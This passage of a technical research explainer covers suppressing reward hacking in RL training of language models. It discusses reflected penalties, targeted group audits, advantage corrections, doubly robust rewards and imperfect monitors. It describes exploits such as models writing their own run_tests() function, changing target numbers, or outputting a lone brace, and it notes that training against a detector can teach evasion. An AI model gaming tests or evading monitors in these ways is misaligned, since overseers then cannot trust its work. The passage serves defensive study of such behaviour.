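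*High Probability Convergence of Clipped-SGD Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2023) notes that a clipped gradient is a biased estimate of the true one. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) shows that some bias is unavoidable when gradients are random, because the average of clipped gradients differs from the clipped average. A higher limit reduces the bias but cannot remove it in general. Li and colleagues, who set the limit to 1.0 in both of their training set-ups, say that clipping breaks the link between equal average gradients and equal average changes in the parameters. So do optimizers such as Adam. (GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also limits how hard a penalty can push.)

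### Correcting the gradient instead of the reward

Moya and colleagues subtract a correction from the gradient without changing the rewards. Their goal, which they call selective control, is to make exploits less common without making correct answers less common. The judge's scores alone can't guarantee selective control, just as they can't reveal exploits. If someone swapped the labels "correct" and "exploit" on all accepted outputs, the same update would make correct answers less common instead.

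Let g be the gradient of the judge's acceptance rate and h the gradient of the exploit share. The simplest correction subtracts λh from each update, where λ sets its strength. But the same parameters produce exploits and correct answers, so this can suppress both. The projected correction first removes the part of h that points along g:

h⊥ = h − (g·h / g·g) g

update = g − λh⊥

Because h⊥ is perpendicular to g, the acceptance rate initially rises as fast as it would without the correction. Moya and colleagues assume that the judge accepts every correct answer, so accepted outputs consist only of correct answers and exploits. Whatever probability the correction takes from exploits must therefore go to correct answers. The exploit share changes at the rate

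g·h − λ|h⊥|²

and falls when λ|h⊥|² is greater than g·h. In words, the correction has to outweigh the pressure that the judge's rewards put on exploits.

The theorem covers exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and assumes that audits reveal every exploit the policy produces. Its second part bounds the share of exploits among accepted outputs over a limited period. If the correction never falls below a minimum strength κ relative to that share, and the pressure toward exploits never exceeds D, the influence of the starting share decays exponentially. The remaining share is at most D / (4λκ), so constant pressure may leave some exploits in place permanently.

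Full coverage is not essential. If h_A is the gradient for the audited exploits alone, the exploit share falls when

λ h⊥·h_A⊥ > g·h

A few audited exploits can thus be enough if the parameter changes that suppress them also suppress the others. That is plausible for many copies of "{" but much less plausible for two unrelated exploits. When experts audit randomly chosen outputs, the trainer can instead divide each audited exploit's contribution by its audit probability, which gives h on average. Moya and colleagues prove this for any known audit probability above zero. They add that the correction from a single batch can still fail to oppose exploits, and that the proof doesn't cover systematic errors in the experts' labels.

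In a simple case, the condition for the unprojected correction matches the break-even condition. On average, replacing a with c for caught exploits subtracts λh, where λ = q(a − c). Suppose training measures parameter changes by their effect on the output probabilities, as the natural gradient does, and can adjust each kind of output separately. Then g·h = p(1 − p)(a − m) and |h|² = p(1 − p), so the exploit share falls when λ is greater than a − m, which is the break-even condition. A real network shares parameters between exploits and correct answers, so the penalty needed may be higher or lower than the reward edge.

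Projection makes the condition stricter in this simple case because the projected correction leaves in place the reward for being accepted, which exploits still receive. If P is the acceptance rate and G is the share of correct answers, λ has to exceed P(1 − P) / G. With m = 0.2, this threshold is about 0.8 while exploits are rare, the same as without projection. It rises to 1.6 when exploits make up a quarter of all outputs and to 2.4 when they make up half.

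Moya and colleagues first tested the method with exact gradients on small artificial policies that chose among 48 fixed responses to each of eight prompts. With a neural policy, the projected correction reduced exploits while increasing correct answers. The unprojected correction at first reduced both exploits and correct answers. When the audits covered only a fixed subset of responses, wider coverage led to fewer exploits at the end of training.

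The next experiment used a language model with half a billion parameters and the judge that checks only the last two digits. Each run had 20 rounds of 16 outputs. The table shows averages over five runs on test prompts.

| Training | Accepted outputs audited | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 0% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
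| Unprojected correction | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs worked almost as well as auditing all of them, with 72 audits per run instead of 293. Projection mainly made learning faster. With full audits, 85.0% of answers were correct after five rounds with projection and 65.6% without it, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

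This test is much easier than the running example. With 39% exploits at the start and a quarter of accepted outputs audited, the first round would contain a catch about four times in five. In the running example, only about one step in 195 contains a catch at the start. The test also provides little evidence about large penalties for rare catches, because Moya and colleagues rescale each correction to roughly the length of the optimizer's own step, so dividing by the audit probability has no effect on the correction's size. At an audit share of 1%, the correction from a catch would still be only about as large as one ordinary step, which is the same difficulty that clipping creates.

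Li and colleagues later tried an adapted version of projection on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task with an editable test file, starting from a policy with about 25% exploits. When they trained all of the model's parameters, the original rule made the policy collapse within one step, so they computed the projection in Adam's scaling, where the theorem no longer applies. They audited 28% of accepted outputs. Exploits rose to 64.8% with projection and fell to 15.2% without it, in one run each. They note that under projection the judge's reward keeps reinforcing exploits at every step, which is also why projection needs a stronger correction in the simple case.

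## Experiments with a limited audit budget

Li and colleagues compared the projected correction with a simpler method, which changes the rewards of caught exploits without correcting the gradient. In the same Countdown-Code set-up, the simpler method reduced exploits to 0.08% of outputs, with fewer audits than either version of the gradient correction. Its success depended on which outputs it audited and what reward it gave to caught exploits.

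They tested these choices in two coding environments. In Countdown-Code, the policy cheats mainly by changing the target number. The other environment uses programming problems from the website LeetCode, where the model cheats by writing its own run_tests() function, an exploit that Deng and colleagues also studied. In both environments, programs do the audits instead of experts. The LeetCode audit runs the real tests, and the Countdown-Code audit checks the model's expression against the original numbers and target.

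| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
| Outputs per step | 16 groups of 16 | 32 groups of 8 |
| Exploit share at the start | 24.2% | 25.4% |
| Reward for an accepted output (a) | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Reward for a failed output (b) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Audit budget, as a share of accepted outputs | 33% | 28% |

Every run started from a policy trained without audits until about a quarter of its outputs were exploits. The policy then trained for another 40 steps. The late exploit share is the average share of outputs that were exploits over the last ten steps.

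The audit budgets are large compared with the running example. The best method used 1,314 to 1,403 audits per run, or 13% to 14% of all outputs. At five minutes per output, an expert would need about 110 to 117 hours to audit one run.

### A reward below failure

Suppose a Countdown-Code group contains four exploits and four failed attempts. The judge gives the exploits 1.2 and the failures 0.2, so GRPO assigns advantages of +0.94 and −0.94. If an audit catches all four exploits and gives them the same reward as failures (c = b), every advantage becomes zero, as with the lone brace. The group then neither encourages nor discourages exploits.

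Li and colleagues instead use the reflected correction value

c = 2b − a

which is as far below the failure reward as the judge's reward was above it. In Countdown-Code it is −0.8, and in LeetCode −2.5. The group's rewards are now −0.8 for exploits and 0.2 for failures, so the advantages become −0.94 and +0.94. The audit has exactly reversed the original push.

The choice of c matters because most exploits go unchecked. With c = b, a caught all-exploit group drops out of the update, but the uncaught groups still reinforce the exploit, so the update favors the exploit overall until audits cover every such group. With the reflected value, each caught group can cancel the effect of an uncaught one.

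Giving caught exploits the failure reward discourages them in groups where another output has genuinely solved the task, because they then score below the group's average. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) gives confirmed exploits a reward of zero, like any failure, and trains only on groups that contain both successes and failures. It therefore excludes any group whose only accepted outputs were confirmed exploits.

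The table shows what the correction value changed in LeetCode. Each row is one run.

| Audited at each step | Correction value | Late exploit share | Audits used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 53.4% | 0 |
| 8 random groups | b | 42.5% | 4,069 |
| 8 groups with the fewest accepted outputs | b | 46.4% | 3,348 |
| 8 groups with the fewest accepted outputs | 2b − a | 0.04% | 1,779 |
| All groups | b | 3.1% | 5,161 |

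With c = b, choosing the groups carefully brought no benefit. As exploits spread, the share of them in groups where the judge accepted at least 12 of 16 outputs rose from about half to over 80%. The eight groups with the fewest accepted outputs then held no more exploits than random groups did.

Even full audits were unreliable with c = b. Three later runs with these settings had late exploit shares of 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4%, whereas full audits with the reflected value left no exploits. Under full audits with c = b, a program earns the same reward with or without its own run_tests(), which may be why the three runs ended so far apart. Between 1.8% and 43% of their late outputs still contained such a function, compared with at most 0.12% under the reflected value. A program with its own run_tests() counts as an exploit only if it fails the real tests.

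### Choosing which groups to audit

An exploit gains most where few other outputs in its group succeed, and these groups also take few audits to check completely. Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups in each batch, in order from the fewest outputs accepted by the judge to the most. When the next group would exceed the budget, they audit it with a probability that keeps the expected number of audits at the limit.

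A small example has three groups of eight outputs, with one, two and six accepted. Every accepted output is an exploit. The push in the table is the sum of the exploits' advantages.

| Accepted outputs | Push without an audit | Push after an audit with 2b − a | Change per audited output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −2.47 | −4.95 |
| 2 | +3.24 | −3.24 | −3.24 |
| 6 | +3.24 | −3.24 | −1.08 |

Without audits, the total push toward exploits is +8.96. With a budget of one third, the team can audit three of the nine accepted outputs. If it uses those audits on the two smaller groups, the total falls to −2.47 and the update makes exploits less likely. If it audits the groups in random order, the total averages +1.62 and exploits continue to grow.

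Li and colleagues prove that their order leaves the smallest push on exploits among designs that choose whole groups by their number of accepted outputs and use one fixed correction value. The proof assumes that an audit never achieves more in a group with more accepted outputs than in one with fewer. Real groups can violate this assumption because they mix exploits with correct answers. The researchers checked 144 combinations of saved policies, penalties, budgets and scoring rules, and the order was optimal in 123 and extremely close to optimal in the rest.

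### Targeted and random audits

In the main LeetCode comparison, every audit method used the reflected correction value and the 33% budget. Each audit method had three runs, and training without audits had one.

| Order of audits | Late exploit share |
|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest accepted outputs first | 0.08%, 0.00%, 0.16% |
| Groups in random order | 36.3%, 51.7%, 45.0% |
| Single accepted outputs at random | 45.6%, 49.9%, 55.8% |
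| No audits | 53.4% |

The targeted audits removed nearly all exploits within about ten steps. In the first five steps, while the policies were still similar, 55% to 63% of targeted audits caught an exploit, compared with 44% to 46% of audits that checked groups in random order. This difference is fairly modest, so much of the advantage probably comes from each targeted catch having a larger effect.

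Targeting also used about half as many audits over the whole run. The budget is a share of the accepted outputs, which include exploits, so it shrinks as exploits disappear and grows if they spread. The result was the same in one run on Countdown-Code, where auditing groups in random order left a late exploit share of 50.1%, compared with 0.08% for targeted audits, and used 69% more audits.

The exploits carried over to new problems. After random group audits, 49% to 62% of outputs on LeetCode test problems were exploits, up from 14.9% at the start. After targeted audits, the figure was at most 0.3%. The number of test problems the policy solved did not differ detectably between the two methods, which suggests that most LeetCode exploits replaced programs that would have failed. In Countdown-Code, targeting also raised test accuracy by 5.3 points.

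Targeted audits also need a minimum budget. In LeetCode, auditing 20% of accepted outputs was enough to keep the late exploit share at 0.12% and 0.27% in two runs. When only 10% were audited, the shares were 40.2% and 45.0%, because corrections in so few groups couldn't outweigh the rewards for unaudited exploits.

A later start seems to raise this minimum. In another LeetCode run, the researchers began the audits at step 120 of the unaudited training instead of step 80. By then, exploits had probably reached about half of all outputs, judging by the run without audits. Targeted audits at the 20% budget left a late exploit share of 31.3%. This is only one run, but it is consistent with the idea that audits that can control exploits when started early may fail when started later.

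### Does the break-even formula explain the failures?

The break-even share of audits is (a − m) / (a − c), where m is the average reward of the other outputs. With the reflected value, a − c equals 2(a − b). If all the other outputs fail, m = b and the break-even share is 50% whatever the rewards are, which is well above the coverage either budget provides.

The requirement falls as more of the other outputs are correct. If a fraction x of them are correct and the rest earn b, then m = b + x(a − b) and the break-even share becomes

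(1 − x) / 2

A 33% budget is then enough once x exceeds 34%, and a 28% budget is enough once x exceeds 44%. In the LeetCode run without audits, 53.4% of late outputs were exploits and 37.0% were correct, so about 79% of the non-exploits were correct. When applied to the whole batch, the formula wrongly predicts that random audits with about 10% coverage would be enough.

Separating problems by difficulty helps less than one might expect. After random group audits, exploits made up 31.8% of outputs on the hardest third of held-out problems and 1.9% on the easiest third. But 60.3% of outputs on the hardest third were correct, which is 88% of the outputs that weren't exploits. The formula would require even less coverage on the hardest third.

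The LeetCode result makes more sense if the policy learns a habit of writing its own tests. Outputs included their own tests 94.0% of the time on the hardest third of these held-out problems and 98.6% of the time on the easiest third. Many of those programs were correct, and an audit doesn't change the reward of a correct program. The useful comparison is therefore between a program with its own tests and the same program without them.

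Suppose a fraction x of programs are correct with or without their own tests, and the judge accepts every program that includes them. Tests and audits then change the reward only for wrong programs. Including tests raises the average reward by (1 − x)(a − b), and auditing a random share q lowers it by q(1 − x) × 2(a − b). The factor 1 − x cancels, so break-even coverage is 50% on every problem. Random audits at 33% were below this level and failed, as expected.

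In Countdown-Code, an output can't be both correct and an exploit in this way. The 50% figure applies if the policy changes the target mainly when it would otherwise have failed, which is plausible for this task. The formula also leaves out differences between groups, so it cannot explain why targeted audits work with as little as 20% coverage.

### Group normalization and large penalties

A heavier penalty lowers the break-even share in the formula. With a penalty of c = −11.5 in LeetCode, the break-even share against failed outputs would be 20%. But when Li and colleagues used this penalty and audited whole groups at random with a probability of 40%, exploits persisted in both runs.

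The division by the group's standard deviation largely explains this. In a group of exploits and failures, a heavier penalty increases the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, which cancels. Every correction value below b therefore reverses the advantages equally. If an exploit's advantage is A without an audit and −A after one, random whole-group audits with probability q give it an average of

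(1 − q)A − qA = (1 − 2q)A

This is negative only if q is above 50%. At the running example's 1% audit rate, a lone exploit among seven failures has an average advantage of +2.43, whether the penalty is −1 or −1,000. Heavier penalties have some effect in groups that also contain correct answers, but often too little. Much lighter penalties can work when the right groups are audited. In one LeetCode run, targeted audits with c = −0.25 also suppressed the exploit.

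Normalization causes a further problem for the inverse-propensity correction of single outputs. In Countdown-Code, this correction gives a caught exploit a reward of

1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2) / 0.28 = −5.94

Suppose the audit catches one of the four exploits in the earlier group of eight. Its reward of −5.94 pulls the group's mean down to −0.19, while the other three exploits still receive 1.2. After normalization, the caught exploit gets −2.42, the three uncaught ones get +0.59 each, and the failures get +0.17 each. The single penalty therefore puts every other output above the group's average, including the exploits that the audit missed.

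An even larger penalty would barely help, because no normalized advantage in a group of K outputs can be lower than −(K − 1)/√K, which is −2.47 for eight outputs. The table gives the push on the four exploits, averaged over the chances that the audit catches none, some or all of them.

| Audits | Average push on the four exploits |
|---|---|
| None | +3.74 |
| 28% of outputs, inverse-propensity correction | +0.13 |
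| All outputs, c = −0.8 | −3.74 |

With normalization, the inverse-propensity correction no longer matches the full audit on average and leaves a slight push towards exploits in this group. As audits become rarer, the push approaches what it would be with no audits. With this correction, the exploit share late in Countdown-Code training was 19.1% with normalization and 0.8% without it.

A similar problem arises when a team tries to correct for a judge's known error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) subtracts one constant from each reward and divides by another. When there are only two possible rewards, normalizing within the group would cancel this correction entirely. The method therefore normalizes with a fixed or slowly changing scale instead of the current group's standard deviation.

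### Correcting the advantages after normalization

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026) correct the advantages instead of the rewards, in a blog post called *Audit the group, not the patch*, which Li and colleagues describe and build on. The trainer first computes the normalized advantages from the judge's scores. For each group selected for audit, it then computes the advantages that a full audit would give, and divides the difference by the audit probability q:

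corrected advantage = judge's advantage + (audited advantage − judge's advantage) / q

Unaudited groups keep the judge's advantages. In the example with four exploits and q = 28%, an audited exploit gets an advantage of 0.94 − 1.87/0.28, or about −5.7, and an unaudited one keeps +0.94. The average is −0.94, the same as under a full audit. The limit of −2.47 no longer applies because the division by q comes after normalization.

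This correction works with smaller budgets. In LeetCode, ordinary targeted audits of 10% of accepted outputs failed, but the correction reduced the late exploit share to 0.82% at that rate, with 540 audits. Li and colleagues also multiplied the changes in advantage from their targeted audits by 3.1, which reduced the share to 0.04% with 456 audits, or about 4.5% of all outputs. A heavier penalty on the rewards, c = −11.5, had only a temporary effect at the same budget. Each result comes from one run.

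Even 456 audits is several times the 1% share in the running example. If only 1% of groups were audited, the same formula would give each exploit in an audited group of this kind an advantage of about −186, and gradient clipping would remove much of the correction, as it does with large penalties on rewards.

Sakib and colleagues measured how much audit-based estimates vary on a fixed set of attempts by coding agents, without training a policy. To reduce this variation, they favour groups with more accepted outputs, the opposite of Li and colleagues' order. Sakib and colleagues aim to estimate accurately what a full audit would have shown, whereas Li and colleagues aim to discourage exploits as strongly as possible with a limited number of audits.

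### What noisy corrections cost in accuracy

Unbiased corrections can suppress exploits and still produce a worse model. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 Countdown-Code test problems, as the difference in points from the targeted-audit run with the same random seed.

| Method | Difference in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full audit, c = 2b − a | +2.1, 0.0, −2.2 |
| Inverse-propensity correction of single outputs, without normalization | −6.1, −11.8, −7.3 |
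| Correction of group advantages, equal audit probabilities | −8.0, −11.5, −10.0 |
| Correction of group advantages, more audits where few outputs are accepted | −1.2 (one run) |

On average, the corrected group advantages equal those from a full audit. Yet the correction falls 8 to 11.5 points behind targeted audits, while a full audit performs about as well as they do. The loss must therefore come from the randomness of the estimate or from how the correction distributes audits. Shifting audits towards groups with few accepted outputs removed most of the loss. To choose the audit probabilities, however, the researchers first labelled 5,250 accepted outputs, which don't count towards the run's 1,498 audits.

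Targeted audits avoid much of this noise because they don't multiply rare corrections by a large factor. They also bias the update, because groups with many accepted outputs are rarely audited. The bias did little harm in these runs, where targeted audits were within about two points of the full audit's accuracy with 28% as many audits.

Answer length explains only part of the loss. Some policies wrote answers that reached the length limit before they finished. In one run of the group correction, 23.4% of answers were unfinished, almost all because they reached the limit. When Li and colleagues let the cut-off answers continue to twice the limit, only 7 of 1,863 in that run became correct. Among finished answers, the inverse-propensity correction remained 4.5 to 5.9 points behind targeted audits.

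Normalization doesn't explain the gap either. The single-output correction ran without it and targeted audits ran with it, but removing it from targeted audits raised the share of test problems solved by about another two percentage points in the two runs where the researchers measured this. In LeetCode, the group correction showed no detectable loss of accuracy, but this is a weak test because accuracy there had hardly changed even when exploits took over.

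An idealized rule given the true labels in advance matched the targeted audits on exploits and accuracy with 648 audits instead of 1,403. It saved audits mainly by skipping groups that needed no correction. No real team has those labels in advance, but a signal that predicts them moderately well could avoid some of the extra audits.

### Forecasting a run from its start

Li and colleagues also tried to predict whether an audit design would work. They sampled outputs for about 1,000 prompts from a run's starting policy and calculated the total push on exploits under the design. They predicted that the exploit would be suppressed to a late share below 2% if the total was negative, and would persist at 10% or more if it was positive.

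The sign correctly predicted the outcome of 33 of 39 runs. The researchers had recorded predictions for 16 of the 39 before training, and 13 of those were right. The other three runs ended between the two thresholds, nearer to the predicted one. Many of the 39 runs repeat the same design with a different random seed, so they provide less evidence than 39 independent runs would. The researchers have not compared the forecast with a simpler rule. The forecast requires many audits, because every accepted output in the sample needs a reliable label.

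Three of the misses came from the four runs with the −11.5 penalty and 40% coverage. In both whole-group runs, the predicted push was barely below zero, so a small error was enough to change the outcome. A fixed starting policy also can't show how the groups will change during training. With the same penalty at a 10% budget, the exploit share fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20 but rose to 10.2% in the last five steps. The researchers then reset the optimizer's memory and continued the run. They forecast a late share below 10% from the policy at that point, but it reached 40.5%.

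The size of the push poorly predicted which design would work better. Li and colleagues built a rule that could audit parts of groups and estimated from earlier verdicts where to use each audit. Throughout a run from step 120, it produced a more negative push than targeted whole-group audits, but it ended with a late exploit share of 47.8%, compared with 31.3% for the whole-group audits. With partial audits, chance determines which of several similar exploits receives the penalty. This adds noise to each update that whole-group audits avoid, though the researchers couldn't establish that it caused the worse result.

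### Rare exploits, slow experts and longer runs

All these runs began with exploits in about a quarter of the outputs or more, so audits could find many of them from the first step. Li and colleagues did not test a starting rate as low as the 0.1% in the running example. Whether targeting would help there depends on how much the rate of genuine success varies across prompts.

Suppose the example's 512 outputs form 64 groups of eight, the judge accepts a fifth of the non-exploits, and experts check 5.12 outputs per step on average. If all prompts are equally hard, a rare exploit appears in the same kinds of group as any other accepted output. Targeted audits then catch about 5% of exploits, the same share as random audits of accepted outputs would.

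Now suppose half the prompts are too hard for any genuine attempt to succeed, while 40% of attempts succeed on the other half. The judge still accepts a fifth of the non-exploits overall. But a rare exploit on a hard prompt is now nearly always the only accepted output in its group, and honest successes produce only about three such groups per batch. The experts can check every group with a single accepted output, so they catch about half of all exploits. Ordinary judge errors on the hard prompts would use up some of these audits and lower the catch rate.

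The audits in these experiments also returned every verdict before the next update. A targeted LeetCode run needed about 35 audits per step on average, which would take one expert nearly three hours at five minutes per audit. Training would have to pause until the expert finished or continue with verdicts about an older policy, and the experiments cover neither case. Automated audits can also be slow. *TestJack* (2026), a method for checking the results of coding benchmarks, describes audits in which another agent repeatedly builds the software and runs tests to check a single attempt.

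Mistaken verdicts could be especially harmful when audits target groups with one accepted output, because these groups contain the first genuine solutions to hard problems as well as exploits. With the reflected value, a false alarm changes such a solution's advantage from +2.47 to −2.47 in a group of eight. If experts audited all of these solutions and wrongly flagged 10%, the average advantage would fall by a fifth, to 1.98.

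Forty steps are too few to show that an exploit is permanently gone. The judge still rewards it, and the relapse under the −11.5 penalty began after about 15 steps of apparent success. The targeted LeetCode runs at the 33% budget ended in a safer state, because at most 0.39% of late outputs contained their own tests, even among correct programs. Any regrowth of the exploit would therefore start from a much smaller share.

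## Corrections learned from audits and applied to every output

Targeted audits don't reduce the reward for exploits in unaudited groups. A team can address this by training a second model on the experts' verdicts and using it to adjust the judge's score for every output. If experts have caught a few answers that consist only of "{", the second model may learn to deduct a point from all such answers, including those no expert reads.

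### The doubly robust reward

The learned adjustment will sometimes be wrong, so the team keeps auditing at random and uses each audit to correct the remaining error:

reward = judge score + learned adjustment + audited residual / q

The audited residual is the expert's score minus the adjusted judge score, or zero when no expert audits the output. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) uses this kind of formula to estimate a new policy's performance from data collected by an older policy. The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the predicted rewards or the sampling probabilities are accurate, a property described in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015). A team that draws its audits at random knows the sampling probability q exactly, so it can rely on the second condition.

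Let J be the judge's score, g the adjustment and E the expert's score. Averaged over the chance of an audit, the reward is

(1 − q)(J + g) + q [J + g + (E − J − g) / q] = E

The adjustment cancels out in the average, so the average is right even if g is useless. A good adjustment reduces the noise. The table shows the reward at q = 1% for an exploit that the judge scores 1 and an expert would score 0.

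| Learned adjustment | Reward without an audit | Reward with an audit | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −99 | 0 | 9.9 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −49.5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| −0.9 | 0.1 | −9.9 | 0 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the inverse-propensity correction. With an adjustment of −0.9, the average penalty reaches the same precision after about 25 exploits instead of 2,500. The adjustment also lowers the reward of every exploit it covers as soon as the trainer starts using it, without waiting for an audit to catch one.

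The trainer must fix g before it draws a batch's audits. If it first fitted g to the new verdicts, g could reproduce them. The audited residuals would then be zero, and nothing would correct the errors on unaudited outputs.

An inaccurate adjustment can also add noise to honest outputs. Suppose it wrongly deducts 0.1 from a good answer that both judge and expert score 1. The answer then gets 0.9 without an audit and 10.9 with one, instead of 1 in both cases. If the judge is right about everything except exploits, and the adjustment is off by 0.1 on every output, the adjustment reduces total noise only when exploits make up more than 1% of the batch. Below that, the team would do better without it.

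*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human reviews a good predictor can save when the goal is to estimate an average. If a language model's ratings explain 70% of the variation in human ratings, 2,000 of its ratings and 65 human reviews achieve one target precision. By the usual variance formula, about 200 human reviews alone would give the same precision. But a team would have to estimate the 70% from earlier outputs, which don't contain a new exploit.

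The result about averages no longer holds when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, as with the inverse-propensity correction. The division can also cancel a partial adjustment. In a group of four exploits and four failures with reward 0, lowering the exploits' reward from 1 to 0.1 also shrinks the standard deviation tenfold, so their advantage stays at +0.94. Li and colleagues likewise note that when a detector only discounts a suspected exploit, the exploit's advantage in such a group stays positive as long as it earns more than a failure. The adjustment therefore has to lower the exploit's reward below that of the failures.

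Two recent methods combine a few trusted labels with many automated ones during training. *ABC-Align* (2026) trains a three-billion-parameter model on school maths problems with GRPO. It uses a trusted correctness check on 5%, 10% or 30% of the prompts and a reward model's scores on the rest. It re-estimates how to combine the two at each iteration. Even the smallest share of trusted checks is five times the share in the running example.

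In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) correct for an automated judge's bias in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of answers labeled to show which is better. They compute the training loss from the judge's labels on many pairs, then subtract the error those labels cause, which they estimate on a smaller set with human labels. In tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, this came close to training on human labels alone. They warn that mixing the two kinds of label does not generally remove the judge's bias.

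When the human-labelled answers come from a different model, Xia and colleagues also reweight them to match the answers the judge labelled. Old audits of a changing policy would need similar weights. If an exploit has grown from 0.1% of outputs when experts read them to 10% now, each audited example of it would need a weight of about 100, so a few old verdicts would dominate the correction.

### Waiting for enough catches

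An adjustment trained on verdicts usually needs several examples of an exploit before it can detect new copies. If it needs k catches, the calculation that gave a share of 4.5% at the first expected catch extends to

p = 1 − (1 − p0) × e^(−ks/(qN))

The table gives this share for the running example, for a slower exploit and for five times as many audits.

| Catches needed (k) | Running example | Growth rate 0.04 instead of 0.23 | Audit share 5% instead of 1% |
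|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 13% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 36% | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 24% |

Chance can make the wait longer. In one run in 20, the third catch comes only after the exploit has passed 25% of outputs, and the tenth only after it has passed 51%. Retraining the adjustment also takes time, and if training continues for five steps in the meantime, the exploit grows from 13% to 31%.

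For a lone brace, k is one or two, because a simple rule detects every copy. Less distinctive exploits need more examples. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) avoids the wait for experts by having a language model search the training outputs for exploits, focusing on those with positive advantages. The model writes what it finds as a rule, and a judge checks every later output against that rule. Each search adds at most one rule, and training continues while the search runs.

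The method is fast, but its rules are only as good as the language model that proposes them. It also drops rules that the policy no longer triggers, so the exploit can start growing again if the reward model still overrates the pattern.

### When growth reverses

Suppose the adjustment flags a fraction T of exploits (its recall) and lowers their reward from a to c. Because it checks every output, T takes the place of the audit share in the break-even condition. Leaving aside the rare audited residuals, exploits lose ground if

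T(a − c) > a − m

where m is again the average reward of the other outputs. With a = 1, m = 0.2 and c = −1, the recall has to exceed 40%, or 46% if the adjustment also flags 10% of the other outputs. That is far more practical than a penalty of −79 on 1% of outputs. For a lone exploit among failures, GRPO's normalization again sets a minimum of 50%, however low c is.

Once the condition holds, exploits can decline quickly. With 90% recall and c = −1, their average reward falls from 0.8 above that of other outputs to 1.0 below it. Under the logistic law, their log odds fall by 0.29 per step. An exploit found in 13% of outputs would drop to 1% in about 9 steps, and one found in 36% would take about 14.

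But this assumes that the adjustment misses exploits at random. Like the experts, it might always miss one version of the exploit. If that version made up a tenth of the 13%, it would reach half of all outputs in about 19 steps, so random audits have to continue even after the adjustment seems to work.

### An imperfect check on every output

Li and colleagues took their LeetCode environment from a 2026 benchmark by Wong and colleagues. That benchmark compared ways of using a monitor, a program that checks every output and flags suspected exploits. The starting policy, Qwen3-4B, attempted the exploit in 0.09% of outputs, almost the same share as in the running example. Without a monitor, exploits outnumbered correct programs after 80 to 100 steps in every run.

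In Li and colleagues' unaudited run, the exploit share was 24.2% at step 80. If it also started at 0.09%, its log odds rose by about 0.07 per step on average, between a quarter and a third of the running example's rate. At that rate, with the example's audits, experts could expect to have caught three exploits by the time the share reached 4%, and ten by the time it reached 13%.

The benchmark tested two responses to a flag. A penalty subtracted 3.0, the same amount as the reward for a correct program, and screening removed the flagged output from the update. With a perfect monitor, models trained with either response solved more problems than a model trained where the exploit was impossible. Penalties left practically no exploits after training, while screening left 0.9%. Screening was less effective because correct programs that included their own run_tests() stayed in the update and kept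 reinforcing the habit of writing it.

The results with imperfect monitors, from three runs per combination, do not follow overall accuracy:

- When the researchers flipped 10% of the perfect monitor's verdicts, the exploit took over in one of the three penalty runs. The average exploit rate after training was 15%.
- A probe, a simple classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, was right on only about 80% of outputs during training. With penalties, it prevented the exploit in all three runs. With screening, one run failed.
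- A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time but flagged 85% to 95% of exploits. Its penalties also held the exploit back, but two of its three screening runs failed.

The third case fits the break-even condition, in which high recall can make up for many false alarms. But the false alarms did other harm, as less accurate monitors produced models that solved fewer problems. At equal monitor accuracy, penalties reduced performance by about 2.3 points more than screening did. Most runs either suppressed the exploit fully or ended with 40% to 60% exploits, so three runs per combination can give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

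The penalty run failed because c was too high. An accepted exploit earned 3.5, and a flagged one earned 0.5, the same as most failed programs. At 90% recall, exploits earned 0.8 on average, which was still more than most failures earned. Because c equals m here, the condition requires 100% recall. The researchers suggest a penalty of 4.0, which would lower the average to −0.1 and the required recall to 75%.

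Other runs may have survived the weak penalty because correct programs raise the average reward that an exploit has to beat. The model solved about a fifth of the training problems at the start, which lowers the required recall from 100% to 80% if false alarms are ignored. In the failed run, the monitor missed a few exploits around step 50, enough to raise the average reward for exploits above the batch average. By step 100, exploits made up about 20% of outputs.

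Screening failed differently in one run, where the monitor flagged more than half of the outputs, most of them harmless. This left few outputs for the update, and since correct programs were rare, the exploits the monitor missed strongly influenced it. Optimizing against a detector can also teach a policy to evade it. The monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points in the runs where the exploit took over, but there were too few of these runs to establish the cause.

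None of these monitors needed audits to catch exploits first. The researchers trained the probe before the runs, using exploits written by models that had already learned the behaviour. The benchmark therefore shows what a working adjustment can do, but not whether a team could train one in time. A team that has lost one run could copy the approach by labelling that run's exploits, training the adjustment on them and restarting from an early checkpoint.

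### Retraining the reward model on fresh labels

If the judge is a trainable model, the team can build the correction into it by pausing the policy's training, collecting expert labels on the policy's current outputs, and retraining the judge before continuing. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on short stories by Qwen3-8B and research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge started as a copy of the policy, and a stronger language model served as the expert, giving each output a written assessment and a score.

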